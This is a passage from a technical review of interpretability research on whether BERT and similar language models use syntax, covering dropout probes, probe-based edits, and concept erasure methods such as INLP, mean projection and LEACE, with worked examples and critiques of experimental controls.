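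| Question-answering | NP/VP | 256 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? |

In the Coordination suite for the masked-word model, distance probes without dropout worked much as they had in 2021, and depth probes without dropout had little or no effect. With 40% dropout, both had much larger effects, although depth edits still had less effect than distance edits. Edits in earlier layers tended to change the output more, perhaps because the model has already used the parse by the later layers.

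Depth edits work once the probe has dropout, so the 2021 null result for depth was probably a false negative, though the 2021 experiments used the larger BERT.

The sentence in the Coordination suite can mean that the stranger saw that both the men and the women were tall, or that the stranger saw the men while the women were tall. The researchers measured the probability that the question-answering model's answer starts in the first noun phrase, "the men". Ordinary depth probes gave noisy results, and ordinary distance probes had a small effect. Dropout made the effects larger and more stable. At layer 2, the two parses shifted the model's predictions by at most 2% with an ordinary distance probe and by roughly 20% with one trained at 50% dropout.

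In all three suites, depth probes with any positive dropout rate had a larger average effect than those without dropout. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the model does use syntax, contrary to what they had found in 2021.

Other things besides dropout had also changed since 2021. The 2021 models were larger. The new probes trained for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30, and the small effect of the ordinary distance probe shrank when the researchers went back to 30. The Coordination suite, which produced the largest effects, was also new for question answering, while the two sentence types that had shown no effect in 2021 now showed smaller ones. The evidence for dropout therefore comes from comparing dropout rates within the 2022 experiments, where these other things stayed the same.

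The five seeds vary the probe but not BERT, so the error bars don't show whether another question-answering model would behave the same way. The prompts also come from templates with a few interchangeable words, so a suite of 256 prompts is much closer to one sentence pattern with many variations than to 256 independent tests.

Dropout made no difference for the NLI models. A typical prompt asked whether "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" implies "The keys are green". Both models answered yes to every prompt, before and after every edit. Across dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and a range of stopping points, no edit shifted the probabilities by more than 1%.

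The researchers also inserted the correct parse into 486 HANS prompts, such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced." The first NLI model got 50% right by always outputting "yes", and the second got 99%. Inserting the parse didn't significantly change either score.

Tucker and colleagues think these results suggest that the NLI models may not use syntax. This seems plausible for the first model, which had plenty of room to improve on HANS. For the second, inserting the correct parse could have raised the score by at most one point, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. Inserting a wrong parse would have been more informative.

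Probabilities are also insensitive when a model is very confident. If the probability of "yes" is 99.99%, an edit that divides the odds by 50 still leaves it at 99.5%. Measuring the change in log-odds would have shown whether the edits had an effect too small to change the answer.

### Inserting the correct parse

If a model uses the parse, giving it the right parse should help it answer correctly. Tucker and colleagues wrote 288 unambiguous but difficult prompts for the question-answering model, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The singular verb "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet, whereas "were" would mean the keys. The researchers used distance probes to edit the vectors at layer 4 towards the correct parse, then ran the rest of the model.

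The edits raised the model's F1 score, which measures how many words its answer shares with the correct one. Higher dropout rates usually helped more. At the highest rates, though, scores got worse when the edits continued to the lowest loss values. The researchers suspect these edits created vectors unlike any BERT produces itself.

The paper plots the scores for the 288 prompts but prints numbers only for a smaller validation suite, which the researchers used to choose the layer. These are the best results at layer 4 for each dropout rate:

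| Dropout rate | Best F1 | Best exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 75.8 | 64.1% |
| 0.2 | 75.8 | 65.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.8 | 65.6% |

Dropout added 2.4 points of F1 and 3.1 points of exact match, the share of answers that are entirely correct. Nearly all the exact-match scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the suite had 64 prompts. If so, the increase from 62.5% to 65.6% means 42 correct answers instead of 40. The table has no row for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much editing itself changed the scores.

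The validation numbers are too small to establish much on their own. But a gain in accuracy is more specific evidence than a shift in probabilities, because random damage to a vector rarely improves a model's answers. Such a gain shows that the model can respond to the attachment encoded in its vectors, but not that it normally determines the attachment itself, since the researchers supplied the correct parse, which already contains the answer.

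### Why the effects are larger

Tucker and colleagues attribute their results to dropout probes reading copies of the parse that ordinary probes ignore. In their tests, dropout lowered the correlation between predicted and true distances and made depth probes worse at finding the root of a sentence. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that dropout produces better parsers by preventing overfitting.

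In the two-copy example, dropout also makes the fit worse, raising the mean squared error from 0.009 to 0.085, mostly because the penalty shrinks the output towards zero. Shrinkage cannot explain the result in BERT, though, because the researchers measured distances with a rank correlation, which ignores scale, and finding the root only requires picking the word with the smallest depth. More likely, the probes did not use some information that was precise but easily lost.

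Edits made with dropout probes may also have larger effects because they are longer. The researchers compared edits that reached the same loss, but a probe with smaller weights needs a larger change in the vector to reach the same output. In the two-copy example, suppose each edit continues until the probe outputs −1. Without dropout, the edit moves the vector by 2.2 units. At a dropout rate of 0.4, it moves the vector by 3.3 units, to (−1.56, −1.14). At a rate of 0.9, the vector ends at (−6.0, −5.4), far outside the normal range of either coordinate.

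This may be why the F1 scores fell at the highest dropout rates when the edits continued to the lowest loss. The shrinkage is extreme here because there are only two copies. With k identical copies, the total weight is k/(k + φ/(1 − φ)), where φ is the dropout rate, so at φ = 0.9 it would be 0.18 for two copies and 0.85 for 50.

Changing two copies takes a longer edit than changing one, so a fair test would stretch the ordinary probe's edit to the length of the dropout probe's. In the example, the stretched edit ends at (−2.32, 0.63), where x2 still has the wrong sign, so extra length alone does not make up for the edit's direction. The paper does not report the length of its edits to BERT or a comparison like this one.

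**Other features.** A probe trained with dropout also has a reason to learn features that are only correlated with the parse. Suppose a third coordinate, x3, records whether the noun after "with" is a tool, takes the value 1 or −1, and agrees with the attachment, y, 90% of the time.

| Probe | Weights on x1, x2, x3 | Edit of (1, 1, 1) ends at |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.878, 0.098, 0.020 | (−1.24, 0.75, 0.95) |
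| 40% dropout | 0.339, 0.284, 0.181 | (−1.39, −1.00, −0.27) |

The ordinary probe hardly uses x3, because the two copies of the parse already predict y almost perfectly. The dropout probe gives x3 more than half the weight of x1, as a backup, and its edit also reverses x3. If a model ignored the parse and answered only from the sign of x3, this edit would change its answer. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model uses syntax, so dropout would have replaced a false negative with a false positive.

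Comparing edits towards two opposite parses helps rule out general damage, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the two edits also push x3 in opposite directions. The NLI models are another partial control. They show that a dropout edit doesn't change every model's output, although these two models may have been too confident for the edit to affect their predictions.

Several other controls are missing from the BERT experiments:

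- random edits of the same length as the dropout edits
- probes trained with an ordinary L2 penalty, which would show whether dropout itself matters
- separate probes to check whether an edit changed the whole parse and left other properties alone

Canby and colleagues later ran the last of these checks on ordinary gradient edits to BERT, but not on edits made with dropout probes. They trained their checking probes on sentences in which the target property and the other property were statistically independent, so a probe for one could not use the other as a proxy. The same precaution would help catch the problem with x3.

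### Other tests of dropout probes

A few months earlier, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) had used the method in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* to correct trained networks' mistakes. They used a linear probe to edit an image classifier's vectors so that they encoded whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 53% with a probe trained without dropout, and to 54% with a dropout probe.

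In a traffic simulation, one of two cars could not see the other, and only 86% of trials ended without a collision. Using a probe to edit traffic information into the car's network raised that figure to over 99%. Adding dropout to the probe made no difference at rates up to 0.8, but at 0.9 the figure fell to 94%. The split-half test had found redundancy in this network too, so redundancy doesn't always cause an ordinary probe to fail, although dropout had little room to improve on a 99% success rate.

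In a third task, one agent had to find another on a grid with obstacles. Low dropout rates sometimes made the edits less effective than no dropout, while rates above 0.5 made them more effective. The researchers had no explanation for this, and there is no obvious one in the linear theory.

Independent replications on language models are hard to find. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-2, but two of the four researchers had also worked on the BERT study. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so they trained probes to predict the next step of a parser that builds the tree word by word. They used probes without dropout to read the parse from GPT-2's vectors, and trained separate probes with 40% dropout for editing. They report that a high dropout rate improved the edits.

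Their test sentences began like "Even though the band left the party". The party may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". The most successful of their three probes feeds the vectors of two words at a time through a small non-linear network. At layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, using this probe to edit towards the second reading made continuations such as "went on" about eight times as likely on average. (The paper also gives this as three nats, but a factor of eight is three bits, and three nats would be a factor of about 20.) Edits through the other two probes did not have the expected effect.

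Unlike the BERT study, this experiment included control continuations that fitted both readings or neither, so neither direction of edit should have favoured them more than the other. Eisape and colleagues report that the effects on these continuations were harder to interpret. They also describe the effects of their edits as small in absolute terms, despite the eightfold increase at layer 2.

A more decisive test would use a model whose inner workings researchers already understand. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer version of GPT-2 to calculate the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Several methods indicated that the model computes a² and −b² separately and then combines them. Yet edits made through probes with the 2021 method never changed the output as they should have. After similar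 results on a second arithmetic task, Lepori and colleagues concluded that such edits mostly act like adversarial examples against the probe. Repeating the experiment with dropout probes would show whether reading more copies is enough to fix a known false negative. Editing a variable that the model demonstrably doesn't use would show whether dropout also creates false positives.

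## Removing syntax: how many directions have to go

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the vectors. If the model then makes worse predictions, it presumably relied on the property. Redundancy is a problem here too, because the property stays readable if the deletion misses a copy. Researchers have usually kept deleting directions until new probes fail, which can take hundreds of directions in BERT. That number depends mostly on how they choose the directions, so it is a poor measure of how widely syntax is spread across BERT's vectors.

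### Deleting until probes fail

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a property with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to predict the property.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every vector: h′ = h − w(w · h) / ||w||².
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and delete its direction too.
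4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

After step 2, w · h′ is zero for every word, so the old probe gives every word the same output, and the new one has to use a direction at right angles to w. If the property has more than two values, a linear probe has a weight vector for each value, and every round removes the directions of all these vectors.

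Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied INLP to the final layer of BERT-base, then had BERT's output layer predict words from what was left. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. One of the six properties they removed was the dependency label, which is the type of link between a word and its head, such as subject or object. The label doesn't identify which word is the head, so erasing it does not erase the parse tree.

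In the main version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it got 94% right before any deletion.

| Property | Values | Directions deleted | Rounds | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 738 | 18 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 13 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 22 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
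| Named entity | 19 | 133 | 7 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 18 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 11 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

The number of rounds is the number of directions removed divided by the number of values the property can take, following a note in the paper. For the two phrase properties, the true number may be twice as high, because a probe for two values needs only one set of weights and so could remove one direction per round instead of two. In another version of the experiment, INLP removed 35 directions for phrase start, an odd number that removing two per round would not produce.

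Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities are important for predicting words. Phrase boundaries apparently aren't important for this, at least at this stage of the model, although probes detect them with 83% to 85% accuracy.

### Why 738 directions does not mean 738 dimensions of syntax

The total of 738 comes from multiplying 18 rounds by 41 label values. INLP deletes 41 directions in each round, even if a few of them carry nearly all the information that the probe found. So although 738 is 96% of 768, it doesn't show that dependency labels take up nearly the whole final layer. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with masked words, INLP deleted 820 directions for dependency labels, which is more than the vector's 768 dimensions.

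The number of rounds is misleading too. In the earlier two-copy example, x1 and x2 both equal y plus noise, and the best probe gives x1 nine times the weight of x2. Deleting the probe's direction leaves the combination 9·x2 − x1, which equals 8y plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.7. A new probe can predict y from this with 99.8% accuracy, so INLP needs a second round, which removes the rest of the vector.

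Deleting one direction would have been enough. The average vector is (1, 1) when y is 1 and (−1, −1) when y is −1, so the two averages differ along (1, 1). Deleting this direction leaves only x1 − x2, where y cancels out, so the vector loses all information about y but keeps one of its two dimensions. Two probes in a row can therefore succeed even when deleting one direction is enough to remove the property.

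We can't infer the number of copies from the number of rounds either. Suppose all 768 coordinates equal y plus independent noise of equal size. The best probe then weights them equally, so its direction matches the difference between the averages, and INLP finishes in one round, fewer than in the example with two copies.

A dropout probe comes closer than an ordinary one to the right direction to delete. In the two-copy example, after deleting the direction of a probe trained with 40% dropout, a new probe is only 70% accurate. That is still well above chance, so deleting the direction of a probe that uses both copies doesn't necessarily remove them.

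*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every value of the property has the same average vector. A linear probe's average output for a group of words equals its output for the group's average vector, so if these vectors are all the same, the probe's average output is the same for every group. For the usual (convex) losses, varying the output around that average can only increase the loss.

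A property with K values has K average vectors, and the differences between them span at most K − 1 directions. Erasing all linear information about a two-valued property therefore means removing at most one direction, and erasing dependency labels means removing at most 40. This limit holds no matter how many copies of the property a vector contains or how many coordinates each copy covers. To find out how many separate parts of a vector carry the property, researchers have to train new probes on those parts, as Stańczak and colleagues did with random sets of coordinates.

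### Mean projection and LEACE

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which deletes the differences between average vectors. They tested it by removing gender associations from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. One deletion reduced a linear classifier to 50.6% accuracy, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%.

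INLP also had an odd side effect. After 35 rounds, the similarities between GloVe's word vectors matched human judgements better, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection alone gave 0.385, but following it with the deletion of 34 random directions gave 0.478 on average. Most of INLP's improvement came when the classifier was already close to chance. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to act much like random deletions.

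LEACE, the method that the paper of the same name introduces, also makes the averages equal, but changes the vectors as little as possible on average. For a property with two values, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − a · (w · (h − m)) / (w · a)

where a is the difference between the two average vectors, m is the average of all vectors, and w holds the weights of the least-squares probe. LEACE therefore reads the property along the probe's direction and subtracts it along the direction in which the averages differ. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps, and mean projection uses the difference between the averages for both.

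The next table applies the three methods to the two-copy example and to the distributed case from the background section. In the distributed case, both coordinates contain the same large unrelated number, and only their difference reveals the attachment.

| Starting vector | One round of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies: (1.1, 0.8) | (−0.07, 0.67) | (0.15, −0.15) | (0.03, −0.27) |
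| Distributed: (40, 41) | (40.5, 40.5) | (40, 0) | (40, 40) |

In the distributed case, the averages differ only in the second coordinate, so mean projection deletes that coordinate. If a later layer uses the unrelated number stored there, its output will change for reasons that have nothing to do with syntax. LEACE changes the same coordinate by only one unit. INLP does well too, leaving so little trace of syntax that a new probe would get only 50.5% right.

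### Repeating the test on BERT

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments for dependency labels and parts of speech. Before erasure, a linear probe identified about 75% to 77% of dependency labels; always guessing the most common label gets 11.4%. Mean projection and LEACE each deleted 41 directions, one per label, and reduced the probe's accuracy to 14.3%. INLP deleted 779 directions and reduced it to 9.7%.

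The remaining three points do not contradict the LEACE rule. Averages made equal on one set of sentences are not exactly equal on another. The rule also concerns a probe's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for 90% of verb attachments and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of noun attachments and 9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so a probe trained with a standard loss gives the coordinate a weight of zero, but a threshold at zero would be right 90% of the time.

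Erasing the properties had these effects on BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.12% to begin with:

| Property | INLP | As many random directions as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | As many random directions as mean projection or LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 86.82% | about 94% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 70.96% | about 94% |
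| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 90.18% | about 94% |

In the original study, erasing dependency labels lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 percentage points. With the more precise methods, the drop is 7 to 15 points, still far more than the drop of less than half a point from removing 41 random directions. The original conclusion that BERT's word predictions depend on this information therefore holds, but most of the drop reported in the first study came from deleting nearly the whole vector.

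The same is true when BERT has to predict a masked word from its context, which is closer to the task it was trained on. Accuracy falls from 57.0% to 44.6% with mean projection and to 48.2% with LEACE, compared with about 56.6% for random deletions.

In the main test, removing dependency labels with mean projection does twice as much damage as removing them with LEACE, although both methods leave the labels equally hard to read. This is probably because mean projection also disturbs other information, as in the distributed example.

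Dobrzeniecka and colleagues argue that INLP fails its own control for dependency labels, because random deletions did more damage. But the comparison is unfair, because deleting 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing, and the output layer then receives the same vector for every word. The 4.67% is presumably what BERT gets by always predicting one common word. INLP's directions overlapped, and the researchers estimate that deleting them removed only 629 independent dimensions.

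A fairer control would delete about 629 random directions. In the original study, BERT still got 56% right after losing 585 random directions, so INLP may well do more damage than a fair control would. But the estimate of 629 is rough, because the same measure showed one mean projection adding 17 dimensions, which no projection can do. Matching the control is mostly not a problem when only 41 directions are deleted, because deleting 41 random directions has little effect.

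Even the smaller drops may not be purely syntactic, because a word's grammatical category can be almost enough to identify the word. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from the vectors of masked words, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. English has few determiners, and "the" and "a" are the most common, so erasing what distinguishes determiners from other words also erases much of what identifies "the".

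The choice of method also affects which layer seems to matter most. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased 18 coarse parts of speech from one layer at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a probe still beat the majority guess after INLP.

### Giving the labels back

Both studies of BERT included a second control to check that the damage came from losing the target property. They attached the correct label to each erased vector, as 32 extra numbers, and retrained the output layer. If the erasure removed only that property, this should restore BERT's accuracy.

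Restoring the dependency labels after INLP had erased them raised accuracy to only 73.8% in the original study and 87.1% in the later one. Accuracy rose to 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE. Both figures are higher than BERT's initial 94.1% because the labels and the retraining also help an intact model, by three or four points according to Elazar and colleagues. INLP thus removed more of the other information BERT needs than mean projection and LEACE, which left almost all of it.

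But retraining lets the output layer learn new ways to recognise words from what is left of the vectors, so some of the recovery in this control might have happened without the labels. Retraining on the erased vectors alone would show how much.

### Refitting the probe after a deletion

In many studies, researchers delete only one direction, the probe's, from the vectors. If the model's accuracy hardly changes, they conclude that the model doesn't need the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this practice by refitting, which means training a new probe after each deletion.

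Jiang trained small models, with four layers and 128 coordinates, on three artificial tasks. The tasks were to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (parity), how a series of moves had rearranged three objects, and how many brackets were open. Jiang trained each of five types of model four times on each task, for 60 runs in total. In 58 of them, deleting one direction changed the accuracy of a new probe by at most two percentage points. New probes still succeeded after Jiang deleted all the directions of a multi-class probe at once.

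Deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9% on the parity and rearrangement tasks. Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, this removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%, so the small drops from deleting a single direction had been false negatives.

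The result was less clear for brackets, because deleting 100 of 128 directions is very damaging even if they are random. When 32 directions were deleted, the Transformer, the same type of model as BERT, lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% when the 32 were random.

In one of the 60 runs, unlike the others, INLP had to remove only 23 directions to bring probes down to chance on the parity task, but the model still solved the task perfectly well. A non-linear copy could explain this, though Jiang does not establish the reason.

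Jiang also tested two larger pretrained models, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which use vectors of 768 numbers, like BERT-base. After fine-tuning on the parity task, erasure removed 89% of Mamba's accuracy above chance and 71% of Pythia's, while random deletions removed about 1% and 2%. But the erasure was often incomplete. Across the parity and bracket tasks, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before INLP reached its limit of 256 directions.

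Jiang takes this as a sign that wider layers store the property much more redundantly. But as the earlier examples show, the number of rounds INLP needs is a poor measure of redundancy. Parity has only two values, so LEACE could have made it linearly unreadable by deleting just one direction in each run. That would also have left most of the vector intact, making any drop in accuracy easier to interpret.

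Jiang did not test BERT. In the earlier BERT experiments, INLP ran for many rounds, and new probes could still recover information after the first, which suggests that a single deletion is not enough in BERT either. Fitting one more probe after a deletion shows whether it worked, at least for probes of the same kind.

### Editing relative clauses

Researchers can also use the directions INLP finds to change a property instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) uses them this way to test whether BERT keeps track of where relative clauses end. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater", because the verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT's vector for the missing verb encoded it as inside the clause, BERT might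 predict "are" instead of "is".

The researchers ran INLP until they had eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then split the missing verb's vector into eight components along these directions and a remainder. To mark the verb as inside the clause, they reversed every component that pointed to "outside", multiplied all eight by four, and left the remainder unchanged.

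Editing along several directions can change redundant copies that a single-direction edit misses. In the two-copy example, an edit along the first probe's direction left the sign of the second copy unchanged. Reversing the components along both INLP directions flips the sign of both copies, turning (1, 1) into (−1, −1).

In BERT-base, marking the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered that probability by at most two points, but it was only 8% to begin with, which left little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong form a higher probability than the right one, the probability of the wrong form fell by up to 16 points.

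General damage from the edits is unlikely to explain these results. Random sets of eight directions did not produce the same pattern, and the edits had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause or with two nouns of the same number. The sentences used to find the directions were all in the past tense, where the verb doesn't show whether its subject is singular or plural, so the directions probably didn't encode the subject's number. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.

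Linear probes could detect the clause boundaries in every layer, but the edits had the expected effects only in the middle layers. BERT may still use the boundaries in the other layers. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that negative results are less reliable than positive ones, because the edits are linear and BERT's layers are not. After an early edit, later layers could also recover the boundary from the other words' vectors, which the edit left unchanged.

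### What linear erasure leaves behind

INLP, mean projection and LEACE remove only the information that linear probes can read. In the background section's non-linear example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean attachment to the verb, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean attachment to the noun. If all four vectors are equally common, the verb vectors and the noun vectors both average (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove and a ReLU probe can still read the attachment.

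Real vectors also keep information of this kind. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from GloVe in *Null It Out*, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got 81.6% with the same kind of network after mean projection.

BERT can make erased information linearly readable again. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one layer at a time and trained new linear probes on the later layers. When they erased from one of the first seven layers and the input words weren't masked, the probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers probably recovered the parts of speech from remaining information that identified the words. So if a model's output barely changes after an early deletion, the model may have recovered the property and used it.

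Erasing the property again at every layer makes such recovery harder. *LEACE* tests this on LLaMA and Pythia models by erasing parts of speech at the input to each layer. It fits each erasure to vectors that the earlier erasures have already changed. In the LLaMA model with seven billion weights, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasures had no measurable effect. The experiment did not include BERT, and non-linear information could still get through.

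Some newer methods target non-linear information, but removing more of a property means preserving less of the rest of the vector. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a property gets steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions. *MANCE* (2026) is designed to limit the side effects of existing methods by keeping the edited vectors close to those a model produces naturally.

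In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three types of new non-linear probe recovered gender from biographies with an accuracy only 0.6 to 3.1 points above always guessing the majority gender. Profession was still readable 73% to 75% of the time. On another dataset, the probes were up to about seven points above chance, and a different type of probe might find more. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, it is infeasible to protect a property against every non-linear probe without seriously damaging the vectors.

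Parse trees would be harder to erase than any of these labels. LEACE also works with numerical targets, so it could remove the linear information about parse depth by deleting a single direction. But Hewitt and Manning's structural probe squares the coordinates it computes. Suppose a coordinate is √d for half the words at depth d and −√d for the other half. It has no linear relationship with depth, so LEACE would not remove it, but its square equals the depth.

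## Other explanations when a probe and the model's behaviour disagree

A probe may recover a sentence's parse even though edits made using the probe don't change the model's output. The model may also fail on sentences that the probe parses correctly. Redundancy can cause both, but there are other possible explanations. The model may not use the parse, or the probe may have learned to detect something that is only correlated with it. An edit may produce a vector unlike any that a real sentence produces, or change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. These last two problems can also make an edit change the output when it shouldn't.

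### When the model does not use the property

BERT's residual stream carries information forward whether or not later layers use it, so a probe can easily find a property that has no effect on the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a case from outside syntax, in which a linear probe can read the moral framing of a text from a pretrained model's vectors, but the framing has no measurable effect on the model's moral judgements. The framing lies almost at right angles to the direction that determines those judgements. The NLI models that did not respond to any dropout edit may be a similar case.

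Changing every copy of the property at once can help distinguish redundancy from disuse, because the output should change only if the model uses at least one copy. It is hard to know whether an edit has reached every copy, including non-linear ones, but a positive control helps. Disuse becomes the better explanation if the same edit changes the output of another model known to need the property, and an independent probe detects the edit equally well in both models.

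### When the probe reads a correlate

The meanings of many words suggest their place in the parse tree. In "the dog chased the ball", a reader who knew only what the words mean could guess that "dog" and "ball" both attach to "chased". In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested how much probes rely on such knowledge by replacing words in the test sentences with pseudowords, like the "slithy toves" of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which are recognisably an adjective and a noun although neither word means anything. Each pseudoword had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so the parse trees stayed the same.

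They trained two probes on ordinary English sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The other computes distances in the same way, but it is trained to get the tree right instead of the distances. They then ran both on the nonsense sentences.

Every score fell, with the tree-trained probe losing an average of 15.4 points of UUAS across the three models, but on BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe did less well against a baseline that ignores the words and outputs a typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline, in rank correlation with the true distances, shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

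These scores are now mainly of historical interest, from a time when people often cited probes as proof that BERT had learned syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell showed that the probes also used word meaning. They drew no conclusion about BERT itself, because a probe trained on real words may fail on nonsense even if the vectors encode the syntax. Training a probe on nonsense sentences would settle that, but they did not have enough pseudowords. Tokenisation may have lowered the scores further. BERT splits most pseudowords into fragments, and the study used only the first fragment's vector, so the probe may not have received the vector for an ending such as the plural "-s".

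A probe may also be picking up word order, which correlates with syntax. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained structural probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, along with a variant, the polar probe, that predicts the direction and type of each link. They tested the probes on ordinary text and 80,000 artificial sentences, and found that the probes tend to link words that are close together. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy was also lower for links deep in the syntax tree. On the deepest links in ordinary text, the probe did about as well as an untrained baseline that used distances between the model's raw vectors.

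The distance between a subject and its verb seems to matter more than how deeply the link is nested. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the link between "fox" and "protects" is the deepest of the three subject-verb links, but its words are adjacent, and probes handled such links better than the outer ones. In sentences like "some neighbours by some boys rest", where a single prepositional phrase separates subject and verb, the polar probe tended to link the verb to "boys" as well as to "neighbours", and so got the tree wrong. It made more mistakes when both nouns had the same grammatical number, as they do here. The problem was milder in BERT-large, perhaps because BERT reads in both directions.

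Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data is partly responsible, since it consists mostly of links between neighbouring words. They also found that a word's predictability hardly affected the probes, and took this to suggest that probes should work well on nonsensical sentences. This seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky result, but a surprising word still has a meaning and a usual part of speech, which a pseudoword lacks.

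On ordinary sentences, a correlate of the parse looks just like a second copy of it. They differ in sentences where the correlate predicts the wrong parse. In an earlier example, the type of noun after "with" agreed with the attachment 90% of the time. A probe that reads only the noun type is wrong on all of the other 10%, while a probe that reads a true copy is right on those sentences too.

Ambiguous sentences control for word order, but the bias towards nearby words could still affect the result of an edit. An edit meant to bring "with" and "boy" closer in the tree might make their vectors look like those of adjacent words, and the model might respond to the apparent change in position. A separate probe for word position would detect this change.

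### Repeated syntax or different cues

The split-half test could not show whether both halves of BERT's vectors encode the tree, both encode the word's identity, or one half encodes the tree and the other encodes the word's identity.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Conditional probing*, could help to tell these apart. Researchers usually compare a probe's score on BERT's vectors with its score on a baseline, such as word vectors without context, and subtract one from the other. A conditional probe gets the baseline as part of its input. If b is the baseline, h is BERT's vector and Y is the property, the quantity of interest is

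I(h → Y | b) = H(Y | b) − H(Y | b, h)

where each H is the lowest average loss that a given family of probes can reach with that input. The difference is what h adds for a probe that already has b.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can miss information that a layer adds to the word's identity. Suppose a label consists of two independent, fair coin flips. The word's identity determines the first flip, and a deep layer of BERT encodes only the second. Each provides ln 2 nats of information about the label, so subtracting the baseline gives zero. Measuring what the layer adds once the word's identity is known gives ln 2. This may be why Hewitt and colleagues found, after conditioning on word vectors without context, that properties such as part of speech are accessible at deeper layers than people had thought.

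To apply this idea to redundancy, one could repeat the split-half test with the suspected cue as the baseline. The next table shows the excess, in nats, for the attachment of "with", before and after conditioning on the suspected cue, a noun type that agrees with the attachment 90% of the time.

| First half encodes | Second half encodes | Excess | Excess given noun type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Attachment | 0.69 | 0.33 |
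| Attachment | Noun type | 0.37 | 0 |
| Noun type | Noun type | 0.37 | 0 |

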